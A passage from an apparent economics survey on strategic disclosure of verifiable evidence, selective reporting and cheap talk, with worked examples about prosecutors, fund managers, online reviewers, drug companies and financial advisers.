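Hiding bad evidence cuts off the low extreme and leaves the high one. A manager who has evidence half the time and shows all of it would bring investors' estimate below 0.41 in 21% of cases, while one who hides bad evidence never does. Both bring it above 0.9 in 5% of cases. So estimates are more dispersed than if the manager could prove nothing, but less dispersed than if he showed all his evidence, and much less than under full disclosure unless he nearly always has evidence. (Bénabou and Vellodi's customers, who keep quiet about middling experiences, have different motives.)

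The contrast with commitment is sharpest when there are only two states. Suppose the judge again has a prior of 0.3, and the prosecutor has conclusive proof of guilt or innocence half the time. Of 1,000 defendants, he proves 150 guilty and says nothing about the other 850, of whom 150 are guilty. The judge is certain of guilt when she sees proof and puts the probability of guilt at 0.18 when she doesn't, whereas under commitment she was certain only of innocence. The prosecutor gets convictions in 15% of cases, compared with 60% under commitment and 30% under full disclosure.

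Investors can sometimes catch a manager who has been hiding evidence. Jung and Kwon point out that if investors learn bad news from another source, and the manager responds by proving that things aren't as bad as they feared, he must have been withholding something. Suppose he has evidence half the time, and investors learn that the value is below 0.6. If he stays silent, their estimate falls to about 0.25, so a manager who had been hiding evidence that the value is 0.3 will now show it.

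A cost of disclosure has a similar effect even when investors know that the manager is informed. If showing evidence costs him 0.1, he hides values below 0.2, and investors who see no evidence estimate the value at 0.1. He is indifferent at exactly 0.2, where showing the evidence would also leave him with 0.1. The Duke University slides trace this version to a 1983 paper by Robert Verrecchia.

The receiver may also not know how much evidence the sender has. Milgrom suggested this extension but did not pursue it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) studies a hedge fund that trades its own money before admitting outside investors, who don't know when the trading began. The fund's manager can cut off the start of his trading record, but he cannot remove weeks from the middle. Jiang assumes that the manager shows the full record whenever he loses nothing by it, and that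 investors take unexpected disclosures at face value.

In Jiang's model, the strength of a record is the number of weeks with high returns minus the number with low returns. Suppose that the weekly returns were low, low, high, low, high, high. The last two weeks and the last four both give a difference of two, but in equilibrium the manager shows at least the last four, including one bad week. A fund that has traded for only two weeks cannot produce such a record, so investors think more highly of a fund that does. They always remain somewhat suspicious, because worse weeks may have come before the record, however long it is.

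### When evidence does as well as commitment

Unravelling also fails when the receiver doesn't respond to small changes in her belief. Once the judge is willing to convict, the prosecutor gains nothing by making her more confident.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a receiver who chooses from a finite list of actions and a sender who cares only about which one she chooses. The sender knows the state exactly, and the receiver knows that he does. He can make any true statement about the state, however vague. Titova and Zhang find that he can do as well as a sender who commits to a signal in advance if and only if some optimal signal always leads to the same action in a given state and, in every state, leaves him at least as well off as proving that state would.

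Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor fails the first condition. His best investigation reports "guilty" for 300 of the 700 innocent defendants, so the same state sometimes leads to a conviction and sometimes to an acquittal. A prosecutor who knew that a defendant was innocent and could choose what to say would always make whichever statement was more likely to get a conviction. The judge would then hear the same statement about every innocent defendant, and no statement that covers all 700 can raise her belief in a defendant's guilt to 0.5. The prosecutor would get convictions in only 30% of cases, as under full disclosure.

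The prosecutor does better if the state is more detailed. Suppose a court order forbids a man to come within 3 km of a house, and he was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 km away. The prosecutor has phone records that show the exact distance. He proves that the man was within 6 km whenever this is true, and otherwise shows nothing. If the judge sees this proof, she thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the man broke the order, and she convicts. If she sees nothing, she is certain that he didn't. Her beliefs are the same as under commitment, and she convicts in 60% of cases. If the prosecutor offers something vaguer, such as proof that the man was within 8 km, she assumes he was more than 6 km away and acquits. Titova and Zhang prove that when the receiver has two actions and there is a continuum of states, the sender always does as well with evidence as with commitment.

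In another equilibrium, the judge insists on proof that the man was within 3 km and assumes he was farther away if she doesn't get it. The prosecutor then has to supply that proof to win, and gets convictions in 30% of cases. So the variance of her belief can be 0.06 or 0.21 with the same facts and evidence, depending on how she reads a vague statement.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) shows how commitment can still matter with three actions. A seller knows the quality of his product, and the buyer knows that he does. She initially believes that quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She buys the product if she expects a quality of at least 0.5, and a bundle with an add-on if she expects at least 0.75. The seller earns 1 from the bundle and $p$ from the product alone.

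If $p$ is 0.5, the seller's best signal sends one message for qualities between 5/16 and 11/16, and the buyer then buys the product alone. It sends another message for qualities between 1/4 and 5/16 and for those above 11/16, and she then buys the bundle. Below 1/4 she buys nothing. The seller doesn't need commitment for this, because no seller in the middle group has a quality as high as 0.75, so none of them could sell the bundle by proving his quality.

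If $p$ is 0.6, selling the product alone is more attractive, and the seller's best signal widens the middle group to qualities between about 0.17 and 0.83. But a seller with a quality of 0.8 would leave that group by proving his quality, and would sell the bundle. In the seller's best equilibrium without commitment, the middle group stops at 0.75. His average profit falls only slightly, from 0.6125 to 0.609, but the variance of the buyer's estimate rises from 0.038 to 0.051. He has to tell her more than he would like, though still much less than under full disclosure.

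*From Design to Disclosure* concerns senders who never gain from proving the exact state. For example, a customer may know how much a product is worth to her and be able to prove things about this value to a monopolist before he sets a price. If she proved the exact value, he would charge exactly that. Suppose the value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A monopolist who learns nothing charges 0.5. In one equilibrium, customers with values below 0.5 prove that their values are below 0.5, and pay 0.25 if they buy. The others cannot prove this, so they stay silent and pay 0.5. Customers gain 0.156 on average, compared with 0.125 when the monopolist learns nothing, and he also earns more.

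Under the paper's assumptions, almost any pair of average payoffs that some signal could produce can also arise in an equilibrium with evidence. These assumptions are that the sender never gains from full revelation, that states form a continuum, and that the receiver can respond to any message by treating the sender as a "worst-case type", which makes sending it unattractive. For the customer, the worst-case type is the one with the highest value that her evidence allows. Signals that randomize between messages in the same state are still a problem, because the sender will choose whichever message is best for her. Dividing the states into many small groups and giving each group a single message solves this, and approximates the random signal as closely as one likes.

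### Extra tests that the receiver cannot see

In these models, the evidence exists before the sender decides what to show. Drug companies, by contrast, produce their own evidence. In the United States, they register some trials in advance and must report the results. They can run other trials after approval and delay or hide the results, even though the law requires them to report these too. Of 4,209 trials due to report between 2018 and 2019, only 41% did so within the one-year limit, according to a count cited in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026).

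In their model, the sender first runs a public test of his choice, as he would under commitment. He may then be able to run more tests in private, and the receiver sees only the results he discloses. She doesn't know how many extra tests he could have run. If she did, being able to run them would not hurt him. A sender who could run three more tests, for example, would run three uninformative ones and show her all the results, proving that he had hidden nothing.

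When the judge doesn't know how many extra tests the prosecutor could run, the outcome depends on whether he could gain by proving the state after the public test. Dai and colleagues call a belief *credible* if he couldn't gain this way in any state that the belief leaves possible. Both of the beliefs that the prosecutor produces are credible. At 0.5 the judge already convicts, and at 0 there is no guilt to prove. So in some equilibrium he does as well as under commitment, whatever the judge thinks about how many extra tests he could run. When the sender always prefers higher actions and higher states call for them, as in this case, that guarantee holds if and only if all the beliefs he produces are credible.

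Suppose instead that a doctor can prescribe a drug never, sometimes or always, giving the company that makes it a payoff of 0, 2 or 3 respectively. She prescribes it sometimes if she thinks the probability that it works is at least 1/3, and always if she thinks it is at least 2/3. Her prior is 0.2. With commitment, under the company's best trial, her belief ends up at 0 with probability 0.4 and at 1/3 with probability 0.6, for an average payoff of 1.2. Without commitment, a belief of 1/3 isn't credible, because the company would gain by proving that the drug works when it does.

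If the company can run one extra trial half the time, it will run a conclusive one and publish the result only if the drug works. So when the doctor sees nothing more after the first trial, her belief that the drug works falls from 1/3 to 0.2, and she stops prescribing it. Under the formula that Dai and colleagues derive for cases like this, the company gets at most 1.05 in any equilibrium, compared with 0.6 under full disclosure. They also show that if the doctor thinks any number of extra trials is possible, there is an equilibrium in which the first trial reveals everything, which makes her beliefs as dispersed as possible. If she is nearly sure how many extra trials are possible, though, some equilibrium gives the company almost as much as it would get with commitment.

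In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) make every test private, including the first. The receiver knows only that the sender can run at least one test and how likely each possible number of tests is. In one example, a buyer thinks a product is good with probability 0.5 and adopts it if her belief reaches 0.75. With commitment, the seller would use a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones.

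Now suppose that he can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. In equilibrium he uses a stricter test, which passes every good product and a fifth of the bad ones. He runs it as many times as he can and shows a single pass if he gets one. Because he repeats the test, a third of bad products pass at least once. The buyer knows all this, so her probability that the product is good ends up at 0 or 0.75, just as under commitment. If she treated the pass as the result of a single test, she would put that probability at 0.83.

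Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action can always match commitment in this way. Dai and colleagues reach a different result about the doctor because they require her to rule out any state that the evidence rules out, even if she never expected to see that evidence. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, she may believe anything after seeing something unexpected. She can respond to conclusive proof that the drug works by deciding that it doesn't, so the company gains nothing by producing the proof. When Arieli and Stewart add Dai and colleagues' requirement, they reach the same credibility condition for senders of this kind.

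Dai and colleagues' requirement seems right when the proof is conclusive. But Arieli and Stewart point out that it would not apply if every test left a little doubt, as real trials do. A doctor could then dismiss even strong evidence, which seems far-fetched unless she suspects that the company ran a great many trials to get it.

The sender's position is weaker if he may be unable to run any test. Arieli and Stewart show that he can still match commitment only if, in every state, the chance of this is no higher than the probability that the best signal would lead to the action he likes least. For the prosecutor, the best signal never leads to the acquittal of a guilty defendant, so even a small chance of having no test lowers his conviction rate. If that chance is 10%, he gets convictions in 54% of cases instead of 60%. If he also keeps quiet when his tests go badly, the judge can no longer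 be certain of innocence when he is silent, and she puts the probability of guilt at 0.065. In Dai and colleagues' model he avoids this problem because he always has a public first test.

In *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, Escudé (2024) removes the uncertainty about the number of tests. The sender chooses one test, and the receiver sees neither the test nor its result, but she knows what he could prove after each possible finding. If he can prove something that leaves her with a more favourable belief than the prior, even when she reads it as sceptically as possible, then in equilibrium she learns everything he has learned. He can therefore influence her only by choosing not to learn some things.

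The spread of her beliefs then depends on which findings he can prove. If the prosecutor can prove any finding, he does what he would do under commitment and leaves the judge's belief at 0 or 0.5, with a variance of 0.06. If the court accepts only findings that put the probability of guilt at 0.8 or more, he looks for stronger evidence and leaves her belief at 0 or 0.8, with a variance of 0.15 and convictions in 37.5% of cases. If it accepts only conclusive proof of guilt, he investigates fully and she always learns the truth, so the variance is 0.21. Escudé shows that this last arrangement is best for the receiver. If the prosecutor can prove nothing, in his best equilibrium he doesn't investigate, and her belief stays at 0.3.

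## Why is middling evidence often the part that stays hidden?

A manager who wants the highest possible share price shows good evidence and hides bad evidence. Many real records instead contain little middling evidence. Online ratings, for example, include many very positive reviews, some very negative ones and few in between.

The simplest cause is that disclosing evidence takes effort. Suppose a restaurant's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A diner who has found out the quality wants readers to estimate it correctly, and his loss is the square of their error. The effort of writing a review adds 0.04 to his loss, and half of all diners never write one. Readers who find no review estimate 0.5. He therefore writes only if the quality is more than 0.2 away from 0.5, so he reports qualities below 0.3 or above 0.7 and stays silent about those in between.

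A disclosure cost alone doesn't explain why only middling evidence stays hidden. A manager who has to pay to show his evidence still hides only low values, because he gains nothing by correcting investors who think too well of his firm. The diner gains by correcting readers in either direction, most of all when they would otherwise be furthest from the truth.

Hiding the middle barely reduces the spread of beliefs. The variance of the readers' estimate is 0.039, compared with 0.042 if every diner who ever writes reviews always wrote one. It was 0.026 with the manager who had evidence equally often but hid the low end.

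In this example, readers who find no review have no reason to think better or worse of the restaurant. Bénabou and Vellodi object that silence is less neutral in practice, since customers who post nothing have had worse experiences on average than those who post. Their own model explains both this difference and why middling reviews are missing.

### A customer who wants to give a place a second chance

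Three customers, Anna, Ben and Carla, decide in turn whether to try a new restaurant. A meal costs 0.5. It is worth 1 on average if the restaurant is good and 0 if it is bad, though any single meal can turn out better or worse. So going is worthwhile if the probability that the restaurant is good is at least 0.5, and all three initially put that probability at 0.6. Anyone who has eaten there can post a true report of the meal with probability $\alpha$. Otherwise, posting is too much trouble.

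Bénabou and Vellodi assume that customers choose where to eat for their own benefit but consider others when deciding whether to post. Ben posts whenever he can, because he and Carla both want her to choose well. Anna's decision is harder, because Ben will choose where to eat without considering what Carla could learn from his meal.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.8 and that the value of a meal lies between −1 and 2. Within that range, higher values are steadily more likely in a good restaurant and steadily less likely in a bad one. Let $q$ be Anna's belief after her meal and $r$ Ben's belief if she posts nothing. If she posts a report that brings his belief below 0.5, he stays away, and so does Carla. If she posts nothing and he goes, the two of them together can expect to gain

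$$(q-0.5) + \alpha\left(qr - \tfrac{r^2}{2}\right) + (1-\alpha)(q-0.5).$$

The first term is Ben's gain. The second is Carla's gain when Ben can post, since she then goes only if his report is good enough. The third is Carla's gain when he can't post and she goes anyway.

In equilibrium, $r$ is about 0.58. If Anna's belief has dropped to 0.47, Ben loses 0.03 on average by going, but Carla gains 0.08, so Anna keeps quiet. If it has dropped to 0.40, Ben and Carla together lose 0.07, so she posts. She switches at about 0.44. If her belief is 0.5 or higher, Ben will go even if he reads her report, and the report saves Carla from some mistakes, so Anna also posts.

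Bénabou and Vellodi show in Theorem 1 that this pattern holds in every equilibrium in which Anna's silence sometimes gets Ben to go when her report would have kept him away. She hides mildly bad experiences, up to the point where Ben would go anyway, and posts everything better or worse. She doesn't hide very bad experiences because Carla would then interpret Ben's report starting from an inflated belief, and would sometimes go when she shouldn't. This does more harm the worse Anna's meal was.

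Silence is bad news because Anna hides only disappointing experiences, but the effect is small. Ben hears nothing 24% of the time, usually because Anna couldn't post, so silence lowers his belief only from 0.6 to 0.58. His belief ends up below 0.44 exactly as often as it would if she posted whenever she could.

How much Anna hides depends on the restaurant's reputation. If everyone is nearly sure it is good, silence would leave Ben much too confident, so she prefers to correct him. If everyone's belief is barely above 0.5, even slightly bad news would keep him away, so she can't hide much. When several equilibria are possible, Bénabou and Vellodi focus on the one in which she hides the most, which they show is best for customers.

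They also work out that if Anna could commit to a rule before her meal and could always post, she would hide some good experiences too. In this example, she would keep quiet whenever her belief was between 0.42 and 0.58. Ben would interpret silence as a probability of exactly 0.5 and would go.

### Why easier feedback can mean more hiding

It might seem that Anna would hide less if posting were easier. Bénabou and Vellodi's Theorem 3 says that she at first hides more. In the restaurant example:

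| Chance that a customer can post | Beliefs that Anna hides | Ben's belief after silence | Share of first customers who post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.49 to 0.5 | 0.60 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.47 to 0.5 | 0.60 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.44 to 0.5 | 0.58 | 76% |
| 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.5 | 0.52 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 95% |

When few customers can post, Ben probably won't be able to tell Carla about his meal, so Anna has little reason to send him there. As posting gets easier, his visit becomes more useful to Carla, and Anna hides more. Eventually, though, silence makes Ben suspicious. When the chance that a customer can post is 0.99, Anna would like to hide more, but if she did, silence would lower his belief below 0.5 and he would stay away.

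Bénabou and Vellodi interpret $\alpha$ as the share of customers who find it easy to post, which a platform could raise by paying for reviews. They warn that such a subsidy could reduce disclosure, which is true of the range of experiences that a customer would be willing to post. But the number of reviews rises at every step in this example, so a platform that judged its subsidy by counting reviews would consider it a success.

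### A sender whose wishes follow the facts

Many advisers want the person they advise to be slightly too optimistic, but not wildly so. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2016) study a sender who may or may not know the state and a receiver who can't tell whether the sender knows it. They find that what the sender hides depends on how fast his preferred action changes with the state.

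Suppose a minister wants to spend exactly what a project needs, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half the time, her adviser has proof of the amount. He wants her to spend 0.1 more than the project needs. In equilibrium, he hides the proof if the amount is between 0.28 and 0.48, and she spends 0.48 whenever he is silent. If the project needs 0.4, he would like her to spend 0.5, and 0.48 is closer to that than the 0.4 she would spend if she saw the proof. If it needs 0.1, he wants her to spend 0.2, so he shows her the proof because 0.48 is too much even for him. If it needs 0.6, he also shows it, because she would spend too little if he stayed silent.

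Let $\theta$ be the amount needed, $s$ the adviser's preferred spending and $a$ her spending after silence. When $s$ lies between $\theta$ and $a$, he shows his proof if $s$ is closer to $\theta$ than to $a$, which means $2s - \theta < a$. If $s$ rises more than half as fast as $\theta$, then $2s - \theta$ increases with $\theta$, so he reveals the low amounts and hides the ones closer to $a$. If $s$ rises less than half as fast, he hides the low amounts instead. Hummel and colleagues prove that one half is the dividing line in general.

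The manager who wants the highest possible share price is on the other side of this line, since his wishes don't depend on the facts. A sender on that side can also hide both extremes. In one of Hummel and colleagues' examples, the state is equally likely to be anywhere from −50 to 50, and the sender knows it half the time. His preferred action rises 0.45 times as fast as the receiver's, and they agree when the state is about 0.34. In one equilibrium, he reveals only states from about −2.6 to 29.5, roughly a third of the range. In another, with the same preferences and evidence, he reveals only those from about −0.05 to 4.2, roughly 4% of the range.

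The minister does better with a more loyal adviser, because an adviser hides a range of evidence twice as wide as the extra spending he wants. Beyond a certain point, though, wanting more doesn't widen the range. Advisers who want 0.25 and 0.3 more than she does both hide everything below 0.41, which was also the cutoff for the manager who has evidence half the time.

When the adviser wants 0.1 more, the variance of the minister's estimate is 0.040, again close to the 0.042 it would be if he showed all his evidence. As with the manager, silence lowers the estimate more when the sender is more likely to have proof, so an adviser who had proof 90% of the time would hide lower amounts, between 0.12 and 0.32.

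### Senders who dislike disagreement

Some people withhold information to avoid an argument. *Disliking to disagree* (Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann, 2026) models a sender and a receiver who start from different beliefs and know it. The sender wants to minimise *perceived disagreement*, which is the gap the receiver would expect between their beliefs if they both saw the sender's evidence.

Suppose a woman expects a new tax to leave local rents unchanged, and a friend expects it to raise them by 1%. Half the time, he has seen a study that she hasn't. She would move halfway from her estimate to the study's finding. He is less confident in his estimate, so he would move three quarters of the way. If the study finds a 1% fall, both end up at −0.5%. The further the finding is from −1% in either direction, the more they disagree. A finding of a 3% rise or a 5% fall would leave them as far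 apart as they were at the start.

The friend shows any finding from about −5% to 3% and hides more extreme ones. The middle of this range, −1%, is closer to her expectation of 0% than to his of 1%. In general, the evidence such senders disclose tends to confirm what the more confident party already believed. If the two were equally confident, every finding would bring them closer together, and he would show them all.

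He does the reverse of hiding the middle here because he minds the *perceived* gap between their beliefs. If he minded the actual gap, he would want her belief to be close to his own. With the same numbers, he would then hide findings between about −0.5% and 0% and show the rest. If a study found a 2% rise, his estimate would rise to 1.75%. Hers would stay near zero if he said nothing, so he would tell her. Khalmetski and colleagues find that the sender always hides a middle range when he is less confident than the receiver and expects something different.

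The reversal also depends on the type of question. An earlier version, *Disliking to disagree* (Hoffmann, Khalmetski and Le Quement, 2018), considers a question with two possible answers and evidence that can be nearly conclusive. The sender again dislikes perceived disagreement, but he hides a middle range of evidence, because conclusive evidence brings both parties to the same belief. When rents can change by any amount, a striking study doesn't settle the question, and it moves the two parties' beliefs by different amounts.

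In the 2018 version, trying to avoid disagreement can also increase it. Suppose a man is 90% sure that a bridge is safe, and a colleague is 50% sure. The man has a 50% chance of having the result of a test that is 70% accurate. A "safe" result would narrow the gap between their beliefs from 40 percentage points to 25, and an "unsafe" result would widen it to 49. So he shows only "safe" results, which fit the prior of the person with the more extreme view.

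When he says nothing, she suspects an "unsafe" result and perceives a gap of 0.43. He was trying to make the gap smaller, but he expects the perceived gap to average 0.373, compared with 0.368 if he had committed to showing everything. This is because she thinks half of all results say "unsafe", while he thinks only about a third do, so in his view she suspects him of hiding something more often than she should. The actual gap can also grow. An outsider who is 70% sure that the bridge is safe would expect the actual gap to average 0.383 with hiding and 0.378 without it. Both increases are small.

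### One anecdote out of many

In all these models, the sender can show everything he knows. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) considers a sender who can pass on only one true story out of many. For example, a politician may have 100 genuine figures about the economy, each equal to the true growth rate plus random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. He wants voters to act as if growth were slightly higher than it is.

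If the voters believed his figure, he would pick one slightly above the truth. But they know his preferences and subtract his usual exaggeration, so he has to exaggerate more to have any effect, and they subtract more in turn. This stops only far enough from the truth that figures are sparse. Near the truth, he has so many that he can find one almost exactly as high as he wants. Further out, the closest figure to the one he wants is usually a bit lower. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the average shortfall equals the difference between what he and the voters want.

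Even a small difference between what the sender and receivers want can greatly change which figures he chooses. If he wants them to act as if growth were 0.1 points higher, he ends up choosing figures that average more than 2 points above the truth. As the difference increases, he moves towards always choosing the highest figure he has, and the typical ones go unused.

But the voters know that the highest of 100 figures is on average 2.5 points above the truth, so they subtract 2.5 points and are right on average. Their estimate has a standard error of 0.43 points. If the politician knew the true growth rate and committed to sending the figure closest to it, the error would be about 0.02 points. Haghtalab and colleagues show that he would want to make this commitment, because his exaggeration never changes what voters believe on average and he is also worse off when they act on bad information.

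An extreme message doesn't have to produce an extreme belief. Voters who hear that growth in one sector was 5% can conclude that overall growth was probably around 2.5%, but only if they know how many figures the speaker had to choose from. If they think the speaker had 10, they subtract only 1.5 points, and their estimate is a point too high.

The loss can make a well-informed source worse than a poorly informed friend. With normally distributed errors, a politician with enough figures is always the better source, however different his preferences are from the voter's. This is no longer true if large errors are more common, as in a Laplace distribution. The variance of his highest figure then never falls far below 1.6 times the square of the distribution's scale, however many figures he has. A friend who shares the voter's preferences, knows the truth and has only two figures can bring the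 variance down to 0.5 times the square of the scale.

### What online reviews can tell us

The best evidence that middling opinions go missing comes from ratings. For *The polarity of online reviews*, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020) collected more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. On most platforms, the majority of reviews were at the positive end, some were at the negative end, and few were in the middle. The pattern was stronger where customers were more selective about what they reviewed.

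Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin report in *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (2019) that an earlier version of that study found this pattern in 84% to 98% of Amazon products, depending on the category. It was much less common on sites with longer scales, such as RateBeer, which has a 20-point scale.

Middling reviews are scarce at least partly because people choose which experiences to review. In an experiment that Brandes and colleagues describe, people who had to review the last product they used gave less extreme ratings than people who could choose which past experience to review. Schoenmueller and colleagues called this selection the main driver of the pattern in a 2019 draft, and an important one in the published version. Another possible explanation is that the experiences themselves are extreme. In an account by Columbia Business School, Netzer argues against this because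 preferences collected from many consumers tend to look like a normal distribution. That argument is weak, since a large sample reproduces whatever shape the experiences have.

It is harder to say why people with middling experiences keep quiet. Like the diner, they may find that posting isn't worth the effort. As support, Brandes and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which participants were more likely to share extreme reviews when reviewing was costly than when it was free. But people with middling experiences may also forget to post.

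Brandes and colleagues ran a field experiment with a European travel site, covering 189,842 hotel bookings. The site emailed customers to ask for a review on the first, second, fifth or ninth day after their trip, chosen at random. Among reviews posted on the first day, 55% were extreme when the customer had already received the email, compared with 61% when they hadn't. In their model, a reminder would have raised this share if extreme reviews were common merely because customers had more extreme experiences or got more out of reporting them. They conclude that customers with middling experiences drop out of reviewing sooner and that the email brings them back. *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2020) also finds that asking for reviews makes them more representative.

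This result is strong evidence that experiences alone don't explain the pattern, but weaker evidence against the explanation that the effort of posting deters people with middling experiences. The email linked to the review form, so it probably saved customers some effort as well as reminding them, and less effort should also bring in more middling reviews.

The experiment also doesn't show whether some customers stay silent on purpose, as Anna does. She hasn't forgotten, so a reminder wouldn't change her mind. But on the site's scale of 1 to 6, Brandes and colleagues counted a 3 as extreme along with 1, 2 and 6, and a 3 is the sort of mild disappointment she would hide. A better test would check whether the gap in ratings lies just below the rating at which the next customer would still buy, and whether it moves as a product becomes better known.

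How a reader should interpret reviews depends on why so few of them are middling. Suppose 60% of a restaurant's reviews are five-star, 20% are one-star and 20% are in between. If customers' experiences really are that extreme, the reader can take these numbers at face value. If customers with five-star or one-star experiences are five times as likely to post as everyone else, then 33% of customers had a five-star experience, 11% had a one-star experience and 56% had one in between. And if some customers are hiding mild disappointments to give the restaurant a second chance, the reader should also think slightly less of it for every customer who posted nothing.

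## When can unverifiable talk move a receiver to an extreme?

Suppose the prosecutor has no tests or documents, only his word. If the judge convicted whenever he said "guilty", he would say it about every defendant. The word would then tell her nothing, her probability of guilt would stay at 0.3, and she would acquit. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, point out that he never wins a conviction this way, compared with 60% of cases under commitment. (Strictly, his words can still carry information. If the judge acquits whatever he says, he has no reason to lie, and in some equilibria he moves her belief as far as 0 or 0.5. But he can do this only because it never changes a verdict.)

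*Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) explains that if a sender ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state, and nobody is ever indifferent, the receiver takes the same action after every message. But some senders are indifferent, and their talk can make a receiver certain.

### An adviser paid for any trade

A client owns shares in a company and asks an adviser what to do with them. The price will either rise or fall, and the adviser knows which. The client initially thinks the probability of a rise is 0.5. She buys more shares if that probability reaches 0.75, sells if it drops to 0.25, and otherwise holds. The adviser earns 1 from any trade and nothing if the client holds.

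The sender can credibly tell the receiver the truth without evidence or commitment. He earns the same amount from saying "buy" or "sell", so he gains nothing by misreporting, and she benefits from following his advice. Her belief moves to 0 or 1, as under full disclosure, with a variance of 0.25.

He can also be less reliable. If he gives the right advice 75% of the time, her belief goes to 0.25 or 0.75, and she still trades every time. The variance of her belief is then only 0.0625. Any split into one belief of at most 0.25 and another of at least 0.75 is an equilibrium in which he earns 1. His payoff therefore shows that he can get her to trade, but not how confident she will be when she does.

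In another equilibrium, she ignores him and always holds, so he has no reason to say anything informative. Sobel notes that a *babbling* equilibrium like this exists in every cheap-talk game, even when the two parties want exactly the same thing.

The adviser's honesty is fragile because it depends on his being exactly indifferent. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) describes Diehl and Kuzmics's result for a related model in which the state has several dimensions. In that model, the sender can no longer tell the receiver anything in equilibrium if she is uncertain about his payoffs.

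### When a purchase pays more than a sale

Now suppose the adviser earns 1 from a purchase and 0.5 from a sale. If the client always followed his advice, he would always say "buy". He is willing to say "sell" only if "buy" earns him no more on average, as when she responds to "buy" by buying half the time and holding otherwise. She is willing to do this only if she is indifferent between buying and holding, so her belief after hearing "buy" must be exactly 0.75.

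In any equilibrium in which the receiver trades, her belief cannot rise above 0.75. Her beliefs average 0.5 across messages, so at least one message leaves her at 0.5 or below, where the sender can earn at most 0.5. Every message he sends must earn him the same amount, because otherwise he would never send the one that earned less. A message that raised her belief above 0.75 would make her certain to buy and earn him 1, which exceeds that limit.

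Suppose he advises her on 300 occasions, and the price rises on 150 of them. In the most informative equilibrium, he says "buy" on all 150 and also on 50 of the occasions when the price will fall. After "buy", she is 75% sure of a rise, and she buys 100 times and holds 100 times. After "sell", she is certain of a fall and sells all 100 times. He earns 0.5 on average. Lipnowski and Ravid's *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2020) uses an equivalent example in which a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms and prefers one of them.

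The adviser could also sometimes say "sell" when the price will rise, as long as the client's belief in a rise after "sell" is at most 0.25. But these equilibria disappear if she has a faint hunch that is right slightly more often than wrong. After "buy", she is so close to indifferent that the hunch can decide whether she buys, so she buys a little more often when the price will rise. An adviser who is indifferent between the two messages when the price will fall therefore strictly prefers "buy" when it will rise. He then never says "sell" before a rise, so the client is certain of a fall when she hears it.

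If he could commit, he would produce the same two beliefs, 0 and 0.75, equally often. But she would buy every time he said "buy", and he would earn 0.83 on average. So here he loses money by being unable to commit, but her beliefs are just as dispersed.

When the receiver doesn't buy, the outcome is inefficient, because she is indifferent and the sender would gain if she bought. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) proves that when a sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, the outcome of cheap talk is efficient only if the receiver is certain to take the sender's favourite action.

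### Every message must pay the same

Lipnowski and Ravid's general result covers any sender who cares only about what the receiver does, not about the state. Salespeople, lawyers and candidates for office often fit this description. In equilibrium, such a sender must do equally well with every message he uses, because he would drop any message that did worse.

Lipnowski and Ravid say that a split of the prior *secures* the payoff the sender gets at the posterior that is worst for him. They prove that he can earn a payoff at least as high as what he would get by saying nothing in equilibrium if and only if some split secures that payoff. The adviser with unequal pay earns 0.5 or 1 by telling the truth, so telling the truth secures 0.5.

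Telling the truth is not an equilibrium, but the sender can create one by making the more profitable message less informative. He says "buy" before some falls too, until the receiver's belief after "buy" drops from 1 to 0.75, where she is willing to buy only half the time. He can always lower the payoff from a more profitable message this way, but he can't raise the payoff from his worst message, so that message determines what he earns overall.

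Graphically, a sender with commitment can use sloped straight lines to trace out the concave closure, but cheap talk limits him to horizontal lines because both messages must give him the same payoff. His best payoff is therefore given by the *quasiconcave envelope*, the lowest function that is never below his payoff graph and never dips between two higher points.

For the adviser with unequal pay, the envelope is 0.5 at beliefs below 0.75 and 1 at beliefs of 0.75 and above. The concave closure rises steadily from 0.5 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.75. The prosecutor's payoff never falls and then rises again as the belief increases, so talk doesn't raise his payoff.

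| Sender | Payoff if he says nothing | Best payoff with cheap talk | Best payoff with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, prior 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Adviser with equal pay, prior 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adviser with unequal pay, prior 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

With finitely many states and actions, Lipnowski and Ravid show that at almost every prior, either talk already gets the sender his best possible payoff or he would strictly gain from commitment.

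Kamenica and Lin allow the sender to care about the state as well. They find that, for almost all preferences, commitment is worthless if and only if some optimal signal always sends the same message in the same state. The adviser with equal pay has such a signal, because it is optimal for him to tell the truth. With unequal pay, his best signal has him say "buy" before a third of all falls, so he would value commitment. Kamenica and Lin also calculate that with many states and two possible actions, commitment is worthless for about a quarter of all possible preferences. With three actions, it is worthless for about one in 27.

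### Which product is best, and how much to trade

Lipnowski and Ravid prove that when there are more than two states, a sender who doesn't care about the state can always convey some information, although it may not change what the receiver does.

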